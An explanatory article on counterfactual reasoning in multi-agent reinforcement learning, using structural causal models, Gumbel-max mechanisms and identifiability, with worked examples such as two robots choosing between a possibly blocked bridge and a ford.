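# Counterfactual analysis of decisions in multi-agent reinforcement learning

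## What does it mean to ask what would have happened?

Counterfactual analysis of decisions in multi-agent reinforcement learning works out how one recorded episode, in which several trained agents acted together, would have gone if one of them had acted differently. It also covers the reverse problem of what would have had to be different for that agent to choose another action. The agents and the mathematics of their decisions come from reinforcement learning. To define "would have happened" precisely enough to compute it, researchers use the theory of causation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and his collaborators have developed since the 1990s.

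Much of the interest in counterfactual questions comes from accountability. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) uses sepsis treatment in an intensive-care unit as its standard case. An AI system suggests a treatment and a clinician accepts or overrides it. This repeats for several rounds, and the patient recovers or does not. If the patient dies, someone will ask whether a different suggestion would have saved them. We cannot answer that question by comparing average survival figures for the two treatments or by rerunning a simulator of the ward from the start.

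### Agents, policies and trajectories

An agent in reinforcement learning is a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Many policies are partly random, so the agent may act differently when it meets the same state $s$ twice. The probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$ is written $\pi(a|s)$. The standard model of a single agent is the Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the present state holds everything relevant to what comes next, so the history of how the agent got there no longer matters (Grimbly, Shock and Pretorius, 2021, *Causal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

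With several agents, the model becomes a multi-agent Markov decision process, or MMDP. It consists of a set of states, a list of agents, a set of actions for each agent, a fixed number of steps, a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition function $T(s'|s,\mathbf{a})$. Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action, which contains one action from each agent, and $T$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agents take $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. A trajectory records every state and every agent's action in one episode, in order, up to the final state.

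For example, two robots might each have to cross a river by either a bridge or a ford. The bridge is blocked with probability 0.3. A robot that takes the bridge gets a reward of 10 if it is open and 0 if it is blocked, while a robot that takes the ford always gets 6. The state consists of the robots' positions and the condition of the bridge, and the joint action is the pair of routes they choose. In one possible trajectory, the bridge is blocked, robot 1 takes the bridge and robot 2 takes the ford, so their rewards are 0 and 6.

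Robots like these would seldom know the whole state, since neither can tell from the far end of the road whether the bridge is open. The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) models this by giving each agent only its own observation. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) also gives each agent an information state, which encodes what the agent uses from its past observations and actions. The agent's policy chooses actions based on this information state.

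### Seeing, intervening, imagining

Suppose robot 2 had taken the bridge in the episode above. In both an MMDP and a Dec-POMDP, the transition function gives the probability of each next state after that action. But, as Triantafyllou and colleagues point out, it gives no way to infer which next state would have followed in that particular episode.

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and the hard step is from the middle level to the top. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on UCLA's website, matches each level to an activity. The lowest level, seeing, covers questions about patterns in records, such as how often robot 2 takes the ford when robot 1 takes the bridge. We can answer that by counting cases in the logs.

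The middle level covers questions about interventions. For example, how much will the pair earn on average if an operator sends robot 1 to the bridge regardless of what its policy would have chosen? Averaging the earnings from logged bridge trips can give the wrong answer, because robot 1's policy may favour the bridge in dry weather, when blockages are rare. An experiment avoids this problem, and the trial and error of reinforcement learning amounts to a long series of such experiments.

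The top level is imagining. Robot 1 took the bridge and found it blocked, and robot 2 took the ford. How much would the pair have earned in that episode if robot 2 had taken the bridge? Nobody can rerun the episode with the same chance events to find out. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee) uses a car to illustrate the step from intervention to counterfactual. "Will my vehicle avoid an accident if I brake hard?" is a question about an intervention, while "was it the hard braking that prevented the accident?" is a counterfactual.

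The three levels can give three different numbers for what sounds like one question. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary population in which a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Doctors usually prescribe a certain drug to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only resistant patients have high blood pressure. In the records, 74 percent of treated patients survive, compared with 32 percent of untreated patients. But if everyone received the drug, 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if nobody did. The drug does harm on average, and it looks good in the records only because the patients who received it were mostly those likely to survive anyway.

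Of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2 percent would have lived had they taken it. This is lower than the 25 percent survival rate when everyone takes the drug, because a patient's death is evidence about whether they had resistance. Nearly 98 percent of those who died untreated had no resistance, and in this model the drug never saves patients without resistance. An experiment on the whole population cannot measure the 2 percent figure, because that would require giving the drug to people who have already died without it.

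The example is contrived, but the gap it shows is general. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues prove that for almost all causal models, in a technical sense of "almost all", data from one level do not determine the answers to questions at higher levels. Without assumptions about the mechanism that produced the data, more logs will not answer questions about interventions, and more experiments will not answer questions about a particular past episode.

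### Structural causal models

Pearl states such assumptions in a structural causal model (SCM). An SCM has a set of variables that the model explains, a set of noise terms that stand for everything outside the model, and a probability distribution over the noise. Each variable has an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and its noise term. All the randomness in the model comes from the noise terms, so fixing their values determines the value of every variable. In an inventory problem that Bareinboim and colleagues write as an SCM, the noise terms are stocking errors, swings in customer demand and changes in the value of the goods.

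An MMDP together with the agents' policies fits the same mould. Triantafyllou and colleagues write it as

$$S_0 = f^{S_0}(U^{S_0}), \qquad S_t = f^{S_t}(S_{t-1}, \mathbf{A}_{t-1}, U^{S_t}), \qquad A_{i,t} = f^{A_{i,t}}(S_t, U^{A_{i,t}}).$$

The first equation draws the starting state. The next one serves as the transition function, determining the new state from the previous state, the joint action and a noise term $U$. The last is the policy of agent $i$, with the randomness of its choices also moved into a noise term. Any decision process can be rewritten in this way. Buesing and colleagues proved this in 2018 for partially observable processes with one agent, and the proof extends directly to several agents. The model assumes that causes never form a cycle and that the noise terms are independent of one another. Two robots that drew their random choices from one shared seed would violate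 the independence assumption.

An intervention replaces the equation of one variable and leaves the others unchanged. To force robot 2 onto the bridge, the reviewer replaces its policy equation for that step with the constant "bridge". Setting a variable to a constant is called a hard intervention. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) also describes soft interventions, which change the probabilities of a variable's values while keeping some of its dependence on its causes.

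A dice game from Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues shows how intervening differs from seeing. Someone rolls two dice and records only their sum and their difference. If the recorded sum is 2, both dice show a one and the difference must be 0. But suppose the record-keeper intervenes by writing down 2 as the sum whatever the dice show. The probability that the difference is 0 then stays at one in six, because the recorded sum no longer gives any information about the dice.

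A counterfactual combines an intervention with what is known about the particular case. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, defines the value that $Y$ would have had, had $X$ been $x$, as the solution for $Y$ in the modified equations under the same noise values $u$:

$$Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u),$$

where $M_x$ is the model $M$ with the equation for $X$ replaced by $X = x$. Nobody observes $u$ directly, so the reviewer has to reason back to it from the evidence. The whole calculation takes three steps.

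1. Abduction: update the probabilities of the noise terms in the light of what happened.
2. Action: replace the equation of the variable in question with its hypothetical value.
3. Prediction: solve the modified equations with the updated noise and read off the outcome.

A long episode has a noise term for every state and every action, which makes the steps laborious without altering them.

The reviewer uses the actual outcome to infer the noise in the abduction step, but doesn't hold that outcome fixed in the prediction step. Pearl explains why with a pair of sentences. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because Kennedy is dead and somebody must have killed him. Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." To judge the second sentence, we go back to before the shot and imagine what would follow without Oswald's part in it, so Kennedy's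 death is no longer given. A review of a decision works in the same way, keeping only the background from the real episode, in the form of the noise. Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a twin network, a diagram with one copy of the model for the real world and another for the imagined one, joined only at the noise terms they share.

The philosopher David Lewis gave an older, rival account, in which a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours. This leaves open what counts as similar. Kit Fine objected with the example "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started." Most people think this is true, but a world in which Nixon pressed the button and nothing happened, because someone had disconnected the switch, seems far more like ours than a world in ruins. Pearl's account avoids this problem because the reviewer changes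 only what is needed to get the button pressed, which doesn't include disconnecting the switch. However, the answer then depends entirely on the equations, and two sets of equations can agree on every observable probability but disagree about what would have happened.

### The blocked bridge

In the recorded episode, robot 1 took the bridge, found it blocked and earned 0. Robot 2 took the ford and earned 6. Would robot 2 have done better on the bridge?

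A reviewer with a simulator might put both robots back at the start, send robot 2 to the bridge and run the episode a thousand times. The bridge will be open in about 700 of the runs, so robot 2 has a 0.7 chance of crossing and an expected reward of $0.7 \times 10 = 7$, one more than the reward for using the ford. On this evidence, robot 2 made a small mistake.

In the counterfactual calculation, the bridge is blocked exactly when a noise term $U$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, is below 0.3, so the probability of a blockage before anyone looks is 0.3. In the abduction step, the reviewer uses robot 1's finding that the bridge was blocked to infer that $U$ was below 0.3. Its exact value remains unknown but does not affect the result. In the action step, the reviewer replaces robot 2's policy equation with "bridge". In the prediction step, $U$ is still below 0.3, so the bridge is still blocked,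 and robot 2 has a probability of 0 of crossing and earns nothing.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) treats the total counterfactual effect as the standard measure of an action's counterfactual impact. This effect is the expected outcome of the episode under the alternative action minus the observed outcome. Here it is $0 - 6 = -6$, whereas the simulation gave a gain of $+1$ from switching to the bridge.

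Both values are correct. The $+1$ applies to a future episode in which the robots choose a route without knowing the condition of the bridge, so an engineer deciding whether to retrain robot 2 should use that value. The $-6$ applies to the day in question, so it is the relevant value for judging whether robot 2's choice left the pair worse off. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction between ordinary simulation, which yields random samples from the population, and a counterfactual, which first requires recovering the noise that belongs to the individual case. *What is a counterfactual?*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, uses games to explain the difference, which depends on whether the altered run gets "the same" die roll or a new one.

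The answer of 0 assumes that both robots face the same lasting blockage, which is why one noise term covers both crossings. If the bridge were a drawbridge that opened and closed at random between arrivals, each crossing would have its own noise term. Robot 1 finding the bridge blocked would then carry no information about whether robot 2 would, and the counterfactual chance of crossing would be 0.7, the same as in the simulation. The reviewer can't tell from this one trajectory which kind of bridge the robots faced and needs to know how the bridge works.

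### Two questions about one decision

So far, the reviewer has intervened on an action and looked at the resulting reward. But a reviewer may also want to know what would have made robot 2 choose the bridge. To answer that, the reviewer intervenes on the situation and looks at the resulting action. Pearl's definition covers both questions, since $X$ can be any variable in the model. A situation close to the real one in which the policy would have chosen differently is called a counterfactual state.

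The two questions require different information. The reviewer needs the environment's equations, and whatever the episode reveals about their noise, to find out what reward the bridge would have yielded. The policy alone may be enough to find out what would have changed robot 2's action. In the equations above, an agent's action depends only on the state and the agent's own noise term, and a reviewer who has the trained network can run it on altered inputs.

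Answering one question also doesn't answer the other. Suppose robot 2 sets off a little after robot 1, and its policy is to take the bridge unless it sees robot 1 stuck there. Then it took the ford because it saw robot 1 stuck, and it would have taken the bridge if robot 1 had been out of sight. This explains the choice but doesn't establish whether it was a good one. The figure of $-6$ shows that the ford was the better route that day, but it doesn't explain why robot 2 took it, since a robot that always takes the ford without looking at the bridge would get the same $-6$.

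Other agents complicate both questions. When only one agent is of interest, everything else can be treated as part of the environment, including any other agents, as Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee do in their introduction to causal reinforcement learning. A review of a team can't treat the other agents this way, because their decisions are also under review.

The effect of an action on the outcome includes the other agents' responses to it. Under the policy just described, if robot 1 had taken the ford, its own reward would have risen from 0 to 6. But robot 2 would have seen nobody stuck, headed for the bridge, found it blocked and earned 0 instead of 6. The pair earn 6 either way, so the total counterfactual effect of robot 1's action on their joint reward is zero. If robot 2 had taken the ford regardless, the effect would have been $+6$. Triantafyllou and colleagues raise the same worry about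 the hospital, where an alternative treatment may look better only because the clinician would have responded differently, and not because it was better for the patient.

Asking what would have changed an agent's action raises a different problem, because the agents are part of each other's situation. Triantafyllou and colleagues stress that the conditions under which an agent decides generally depend on what the others did earlier. Robot 2 would have taken the bridge had it not seen robot 1 stuck, but this could have happened in at least two ways. Robot 1 might have gone to the ford, or the bridge might have been open. Robot 2 sees no stuck robot in either case, so its policy picks the bridge, but it earns 0 in the first case and 10 in the second. A reviewer who edits only what robot 2 sees will find the change that flips its decision, but not what that decision would have led to, which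 depends on how the change came about.

The agents also share the outcome, so a single number scores several decisions. With the bridge blocked, the two robots could have earned at most 12, by both taking the ford, but they earned 6. If we change only robot 1's action and let robot 2 respond, the total stays at 6. If we change only robot 2's action, the total falls to 0. Neither change would have helped, even though the pair earned only half of what they could have.

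## How is a recorded episode replayed with one action changed?

The blocked bridge example had one noise term and one changed action, so we could work it out by hand. An episode with two agents and twenty steps has 61 noise terms: one for the starting state, twenty for the later states and forty for the actions. To replay such an episode, a reviewer has to turn the model's probabilities into equations that a computer can solve, and then infer the noise terms from the recorded episode.

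### From probabilities to equations

The structural equations of an MMDP give every state and every action a function $f$ and a noise term $U$, but they leave open what $f$ looks like. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe one simple construction. List the possible values of a variable in a fixed order and lay their probabilities end to end along the line from 0 to 1. The noise is a random number between 0 and 1, and the variable takes the value on whose stretch that number lands. For the starting state, the later states and the actions, this gives

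$$S_0 = \min\{s : P(S_0 \preceq s) \ge U^{S_0}\},$$

$$S_t = \min\{s' : P(S_t \preceq s' \mid S_{t-1}, \mathbf{A}_{t-1}) \ge U^{S_t}\},$$

$$A_{i,t} = \min\{a : P(A_{i,t} \preceq a \mid S_t) \ge U^{A_{i,t}}\}.$$

Here $\preceq$ is the chosen order. The probabilities in the second line come from the transition function, and those in the third from the policy of agent $i$. If robot 2's policy assigns probability 0.6 to the bridge and 0.4 to the ford, and the bridge comes first in the order, the robot takes the bridge whenever its noise is 0.6 or less.

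*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) brought this form to partially observed problems. The agent cannot see the state, so its policy equation takes as input the agent's history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. Running a different policy is then an intervention that replaces one policy equation with another.

A Dec-POMDP needs the same change for each agent separately. The state equations stay as they are, and each agent gets an observation $O_{i,t}$ and an information state $I_{i,t}$:

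$$O_{i,t} = f^{O_{i,t}}(S_t, U^{O_{i,t}}), \qquad I_{i,t} = f^{I_{i,t}}(I_{i,t-1}, A_{i,t-1}, O_{i,t}), \qquad A_{i,t} = f^{A_{i,t}}(I_{i,t}, U^{A_{i,t}}).$$

The middle equation has no noise term if the agent updates its information state by a fixed rule, such as adding the latest observation to a list.

### Running the episode again

With the equations in place, the replay takes four steps.

1. Draw a value for every noise term from the values that reproduce the recorded trajectory, in proportion to their probability.
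2. Replace the equation of the action under review with the alternative action.
3. Solve the equations in order of time, with the noise from step 1, and note the outcome.
4. Repeat this many times and average the outcomes. Subtracting the recorded outcome from the average gives the total counterfactual effect.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use 100 draws of the noise for each effect in their experiments. If the outcome is success or failure, the success rate estimated from 100 draws has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. This standard error accounts for the randomness of the draws but not for errors in the equations.

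The reviewer can draw each of the 61 noise terms separately, using only the one transition or choice that it helped to produce, because the terms are independent and the record of an MMDP contains every state and action. This avoids having to guess the noise for a whole episode and discard every guess that doesn't match the record. With twenty transitions that each had a probability of 0.3, only about one such guess in 30 billion would match. In a Dec-POMDP, the terms can't be drawn separately if the record holds only observations, since several noise terms may then jointly explain the same observation.

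The replay matches the recording until the altered action. After that, the other agents' policy equations compute each action from the new state and the noise inferred from the agent's recorded choice. Suppose robot 2 took the bridge at a step where its policy gave the bridge a probability of 0.6, so its noise at that step was between 0 and 0.6. In the replay, robot 1's altered action leads to a state where robot 2's policy gives the bridge a probability of 0.2. A fresh simulation would send robot 2 over the bridge one time in five, but the replay does so one time in three, because the recorded choice rules out noise above 0.6.

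Reviewers who think that an agent's random choice in one state carries no information about its choice in another may prefer to redraw that noise. Buesing and colleagues prove that if the model is correct, a reviewer can infer some noise terms from the records and redraw the rest, and the average over many episodes will still match that of ordinary simulation. In the river example, sending robot 2 to the bridge in every recorded episode would earn 0 in the 30 percent with a blockage and 10 in the others. The average is 7, the same as in the simulation. However, the choice between inferring and redrawing affects the result for a single episode.

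### A first test on a puzzle game

If replays and simulations agree on average, replays don't help train an agent when the model is perfect. Buesing and colleagues were interested in imperfect models. They give the example of Alice, who had offers from two companies, joined one, and has since learned a lot about both. To judge whether she chose badly, she can use what she now knows about these two companies and doesn't need a good model of companies in general.

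Buesing and colleagues used Sokoban for their experiment, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Each episode lasted 50 steps on a 10 by 10 grid with three boxes. To make the game partially observed, they made each tile look empty with probability 0.9 at every step. The rules involve no chance, so they mainly had to infer the starting layout from a recorded episode.

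The system had the true rules and used a neural network to learn the layouts. When the network generated layouts from scratch, many were unsolvable, and the predicted scores of the policies under test were badly wrong. When it inferred the layout from a recorded episode, the error shrank as it used more of the episode, and with all 50 steps the predictions were accurate. The recorded episodes came from a player that moved at random, while the three policies under test ranged from almost perfect to almost random. Importance sampling, a standard method that reweights old episodes without a model, had a relative error above 0.8 for all three policies.

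Buesing and colleagues then trained a new policy on replays, ten for each recorded episode. It did better than a policy trained on invented layouts and one trained on layouts inferred from the first observation alone. But the conditions were favourable, because the network had the true rules and was shown the hidden layouts while it was learning to infer them, and the replays included moves from an expert policy trained beforehand. The paper leaves open whether a system could learn good enough equations without such help. It also points out a danger that applies to reviews. If the inferred noise is wrong, the reviewer may blame an agent's action for something the environment caused, and the alternative will look better than it was.

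### The Gumbel-max mechanism

Most environments have random transitions, unlike Sokoban, and the reviewer then has to choose a mechanism that produces them. The construction with stretches along a line needs an order for the possible outcomes, and the states of a patient or the positions on a map often have no natural one. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a mechanism that works without an order. It gives each possible outcome $j$ its own noise $g_j$ and selects

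$$Y = \arg\max_j \{\log p_j + g_j\}, \qquad g_j = -\log(-\log u_j),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of outcome $j$ under the action taken and the $u_j$ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. In words, each outcome gets a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus its noise, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. The formula for $g_j$ produces the Gumbel distribution, and with noise of this shape each outcome wins with exactly its own probability.

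Suppose that three outcomes have probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) under the recorded action and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) under the alternative, and that outcome 2 occurred. Two of the many noise draws that could have produced it give these scores:

| Noise | Scores under the recorded action | Scores under the alternative | Replayed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 1.5, 0.4) | (−1.51, 0.30, −0.29) | (−0.59, 0.30, −1.21) | 2 |
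| (1.4, 1.5, 0.4) | (−0.21, 0.30, −0.29) | (0.71, 0.30, −1.21) | 1 |

Outcome 2 has the highest score under the recorded action in both rows, so both draws are consistent with the recorded episode. In the first row, it also has the highest score under the alternative action. In the second row, outcome 1 was a close second under the recorded action, and the rise in its probability from 0.2 to 0.5 is enough to give it the highest score under the alternative.

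The replay stays at outcome 2 if that outcome has the highest score under both actions. With the noise held fixed, its score must beat the higher of each rival's two scores. Outcomes 1 and 3 each score higher under the action that gives them a probability of 0.5, so the chance that outcome 2 wins under both actions is $0.3/(0.3+0.5+0.5)$, or about 0.23. Dividing by 0.3, the chance of observing outcome 2 in the original episode, gives 0.77. The replay therefore stays at outcome 2 in about 77 percent of draws and switches to outcome 1 in the other 23 percent, whereas a fresh simulation of the alternative action would produce outcome 1 half the time.

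It would also produce outcome 3 a fifth of the time, but the replay never does. Outcome 2 occurred, so it scored higher than outcome 3 when outcome 3 had a probability of 0.5. Under the alternative, outcome 2's score stays the same and outcome 3's score falls, so outcome 3 still scores lower.

Oberst and Sontag call the general property counterfactual stability. Let $p_i$ and $p'_i$ be the probabilities of outcome $i$ under the recorded action and the alternative. If outcome $i$ occurred, then the replay cannot end in a different outcome $j$ whenever

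$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i} \ge \frac{p'_j}{p_j}.$$

The ratios in the example are 2.5, 1 and 0.4, so the result can switch from outcome 2 to outcome 1 but not to outcome 3. The Gumbel-max mechanism always has this property because the noise stays fixed, so another outcome can replace the observed one only if its probability rises relative to that of the observed outcome.

Counterfactual stability is a substantial assumption, though it sounds like common sense. With only two outcomes, it implies that a treatment with a higher survival rate never kills a patient who would have lived without it. A drug that saves many patients but kills a few who are allergic to it violates this. Oberst and Sontag stress that data cannot distinguish Gumbel-max from other mechanisms with the same probabilities. One such mechanism lays the outcomes along a line in the order 1, 2, 3, and in the example above it would make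 every replay end in outcome 1.

The reviewer can draw noise that fits the record by generating Gumbel noise for one transition and discarding it unless the recorded outcome has the highest score. In the example, this discards seven draws in ten. A faster method is possible because the value of the highest score is independent of which outcome has it. The reviewer draws the highest score from a standard Gumbel distribution and assigns it to the recorded outcome, then draws the other scores from Gumbel distributions cut off at that value. Subtracting each outcome's log-probability from its score gives the noise.

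### Saved seeds, known probabilities and learned models

If the episode took place in a simulator, the reviewer may not have to infer the noise. A computer's random numbers come from a fixed sequence set by a starting number called the seed. Anyone who saved the seed can rerun the episode and get the same result, so using the same seed and changing one action seems natural.

This can go wrong because each number in the sequence goes to whichever part of the program draws one next. Suppose the river simulator uses one number per step for the weather, with rain if the number is below 0.3, and another whenever a robot moves onto the bridge, to determine whether it slips. The sequence starts 0.81, 0.45, 0.12. In the recorded episode nobody used the bridge, so the first two steps were dry and it rained in the third. In the replay, robot 2 moves onto the bridge in the first step, and its slip check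 uses 0.45. The weather in the second step then depends on 0.12, so it rains a step early. A reviewer could easily mistake the early rain for an effect of taking the bridge.

The remedy is to give each equation its own sequence, labelled by variable and step, so that the weather in the second step always gets the same number. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, index their noise by step and reuse it even after the replay has moved to a different state. The slip check still has no counterpart in the record. Its noise is what they call hidden noise, as with a gamble that nobody played, so the reviewer has to average over its possible values.

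Seeds exist only for episodes that ran on a computer. For a board game played with real dice, the reviewer knows the transition probabilities but not the noise, and has to assume a mechanism, such as Gumbel-max, that turns noise into outcomes, then sample from it. The record narrows down the possible noise values but doesn't determine them, so the answer is usually a probability.

In a hospital ward, the reviewer also has to estimate the probabilities. Oberst and Sontag estimated them from 1,000 simulated sepsis records after deliberately removing the patients' glucose levels. In some of the resulting replays, patients who had died went home healthy after a new policy stopped their treatment, even though their glucose had been dangerously low. A replay can be wrong when the equations omit an important variable, even if the noise is inferred correctly.

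### Counterfactual world models

A world model is a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. In a complicated environment, it has to predict many things that no action affects. Kim and colleagues train a counterfactual world model for a narrower task. It also receives a recorded transition, and predicts what would have happened if the action had been different but the noise had been the same. They compare this to editing a picture instead of generating one.

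A model that replays a recorded episode with one action changed can be built in two ways. If a simulator can run two actions with the same noise, the network learns directly from the resulting pairs. Without a simulator, one can train an ordinary diffusion world model, which turns random noise into an image in several passes. Running this model backwards on a recorded image recovers a noise pattern, and running it forwards from that noise with another action produces the counterfactual image.

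The replays are used to train agents. A learning agent can judge an action by comparing its return with the returns of a few alternatives, but the comparison is noisy if each alternative is run with different random events. Using the same random events for all of them removes much of this noise. In a one-agent test with very noisy rewards, this cut the variance of the learning signal by a factor of about 45.

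The multi-agent test is a single-step game with 8, 20 or 60 agents. Each agent sees its own random whole number between −10 and 10 and then picks a number in the same range. All agents receive the same reward, which is minus the sum of everyone's squared errors, so the best possible reward is 0. For any one agent, the others' numbers and choices are noise.

The record helps a lot here. Suppose an agent sees 3 and picks 5, and the team's squared errors add up to 140. The agent's own squared error is 4, so the others' add up to 136, which would have been the total if the agent had picked 3. A counterfactual world model can learn this small correction, whereas an ordinary one has to estimate the errors of up to 59 other agents.

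Kim and colleagues gave each agent one model of each type and trained both on the same data. For every recorded round, they added one variant per agent in which only that agent's choice changed. They collected 4,096 such groups for training and 3,072 for validation and testing. With 60 agents, this took about 437,000 plays of the game. Over six trials, the counterfactual models were easier to learn, even in the largest team.

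They also compared the resulting policies. Their method weighs each real choice against three alternatives, which in a simulator takes 181 plays per update for a team of 60. COMA, an established method, compares an agent's action with its other options while holding the other agents' actions fixed. Difference rewards is an older method with a similar idea. After 10 million plays, the simulator version had beaten COMA at every team size. It had also beaten difference rewards for 8 and 20 agents and was about level with it for 60. The version with learned counterfactual models needs only one real play per update. It reached the highest returns at all three team sizes when only the real plays during policy training were counted, and roughly matched the simulator version when imagined plays were counted too.

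An episode of the game is easy to review because the rewards are added together and no agent can respond to a changed choice, since all agents choose at the same moment. If the game had several steps, the reviewer would also need to predict how the other agents would respond.

Kim and colleagues tested the diffusion method on the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, in which a single agent jumps over or ducks under obstacles. Environmental noise should contain no information about the agent's action, but a classifier could use the recovered noise to identify which of three actions the agent had taken with 98 percent accuracy. This information was not detectable in the counterfactual images, and the trained agents played well. But in replays of eight decisions, about 10 percent of the images had a missing or invented obstacle. Agents can still learn despite some errors of this kind, but a reviewer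 who asks whether a jump would have avoided a collision needs the obstacles to be correct.

Training also works with different mechanisms. Kim and colleagues prove that their learning signal is correct on average under every SCM that matches the transition probabilities, as long as the counterfactuals are exact for that SCM. On RiverSwim, a small benchmark in which an agent swims against a current, they got almost the same final returns with Gumbel-max and with every possible order of outcomes along the line. The mechanisms give different answers for individual episodes, but the differences cancel out over the many episodes used in training. A reviewer has only one episode, so the choice of mechanism can change the answer.

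## When can data settle what would have happened?

Suppose an agent can take action A or action B, and each succeeds half the time, depending on a single coin flip that nobody can see. In one model, both actions succeed on heads and fail on tails. In another, A succeeds on heads and B succeeds on tails.

An experimenter who tries A a million times and B a million times will see each succeed about half the time, whichever model is true. The experimenter cannot try both actions on the same toss. Suppose the agent takes A and fails, so the coin came up tails. Under the first model, B would certainly have failed too, while under the second it would certainly have succeeded.

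The two models match in every experiment on the actions and their outcomes, so no amount of such data can settle how B would have turned out in this episode. A counterfactual probability is "identifiable", meaning that data can settle it, if every SCM with the same causal graph and the same distribution of observable variables gives it the same value. The counterfactual effects that Triantafyllou and colleagues study in MMDPs are generally not identifiable, and the researchers note that adding experimental data would not change this.

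If the record included how the coin landed, a few episodes would be enough to tell the models apart. A reviewer who finds a way to measure the noise, for instance with a camera on the bridge, makes it part of the state.

### What the success rates allow

Other success rates may narrow the range of possible answers. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.7. The agent took A and failed. Let $x$ be the probability that both actions would succeed in the same episode. The other three combinations follow from it:

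| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | $x$ | $0.4 - x$ | 0.4 |
| A fails | $0.7 - x$ | $x - 0.1$ | 0.6 |

Experiments can measure the totals but not $x$. No probability can be negative, so $x$ lies between 0.1 and 0.4. Given that A failed, the probability that B would have succeeded is $(0.7 - x)/0.6$, which lies between 0.5 and 1. The data therefore establish that B had at least an even chance of succeeding, whatever the mechanism. A fresh rerun of the episode with B succeeds with probability 0.7, but this is the right counterfactual answer only if the outcomes of the two actions are independent ($x = 0.28$).

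### Monotone noise

Noise monotonicity is an assumption that picks out a single value from this range. Put the possible values of a variable in a fixed order, from lowest to highest. The variable is noise-monotonic in that order if raising its noise term never lowers its value, whatever its causes are:

$$u_1 < u_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(pa, u_1) \preceq f(pa, u_2) \quad \text{for every } pa,$$

where $pa$ stands for the values of the direct causes, such as the previous state and the joint action.

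Higher noise then never leads to a worse outcome, whichever action is taken. In the example, let the noise be uniform between 0 and 1, with failure ranked below success. A fails when the noise is 0.6 or less, and B fails when it is 0.3 or less. Since A failed, the noise lies between 0 and 0.6. B would have succeeded in the upper half of that range, so the probability that B would have succeeded is 0.5. In the coin example, the assumption excludes the model in which the coin works the other way round for B, because in that model neither face makes both actions succeed.

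Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that if the noise terms are independent and every state and action is noise-monotonic in a known order, the part of an action's counterfactual effect that passes through other agents is identifiable. The formula behind their proof also covers other counterfactual probabilities. For a variable $X$ and settings $pa^1, \dots, pa^k$ of its causes, the probability that $X$ would take the value $x^1$ under the first setting, $x^2$ under the next and so on is

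$$\max\Big(0,\; \min_i P(X \preceq x^i \mid pa^i) - \max_i P(X \prec x^i \mid pa^i)\Big).$$

Each value corresponds to an interval on the noise line under its setting, and the formula gives the length of the intervals' overlap. For "A fails and B succeeds", the overlap is $\min(0.6, 1) - \max(0, 0.3) = 0.3$. Dividing by 0.6, the probability that A fails, gives 0.5 again.

Lu and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result under the stricter condition that the reviewer can work out the exact noise value from the outcome. This is impossible when the only outcomes are success and failure, so the weaker condition suits problems with a limited number of states and actions.

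Laying probabilities end to end along a line puts any MMDP, with any policies, into noise-monotonic form for every choice of orders. The data can therefore neither contradict nor confirm the assumption of noise monotonicity. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* notes that the assumption restricts only the counterfactual probabilities.

Only knowledge of the subject can justify this assumption. It is plausible if the noise represents how ill a patient is, and sicker patients do worse under every treatment. Both this assumption and counterfactual stability fail if a patient may be allergic to one of the drugs.

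### The choice of order

With two outcomes, ranking success below failure gives the same answer as ranking it above. With three, the order can change the answer. In the earlier example, the outcome probabilities are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) under the recorded action and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) under the alternative, and outcome 2 occurred. If the order along the line is 1, 2, 3, every replay ends in outcome 1. If the order is 2, 1, 3, every replay ends in outcome 2, because outcome 2 occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.3 under both actions.

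This example also shows why counterfactual stability alone is not enough to settle what would have happened. Here it permits changes from outcome 3 to 1 or 2, and from 2 to 1. Both orders and Gumbel-max satisfy this condition and have the same probabilities, but the chance of staying at outcome 2 is 0 under one order, 1 under the other, and 0.77 under Gumbel-max.

When there are only two outcomes, stability is enough to determine the answer. In the example with success rates of 0.4 and 0.7, it rules out episodes in which A succeeds and B fails, so $x$ must be 0.4 and the answer is 0.5.

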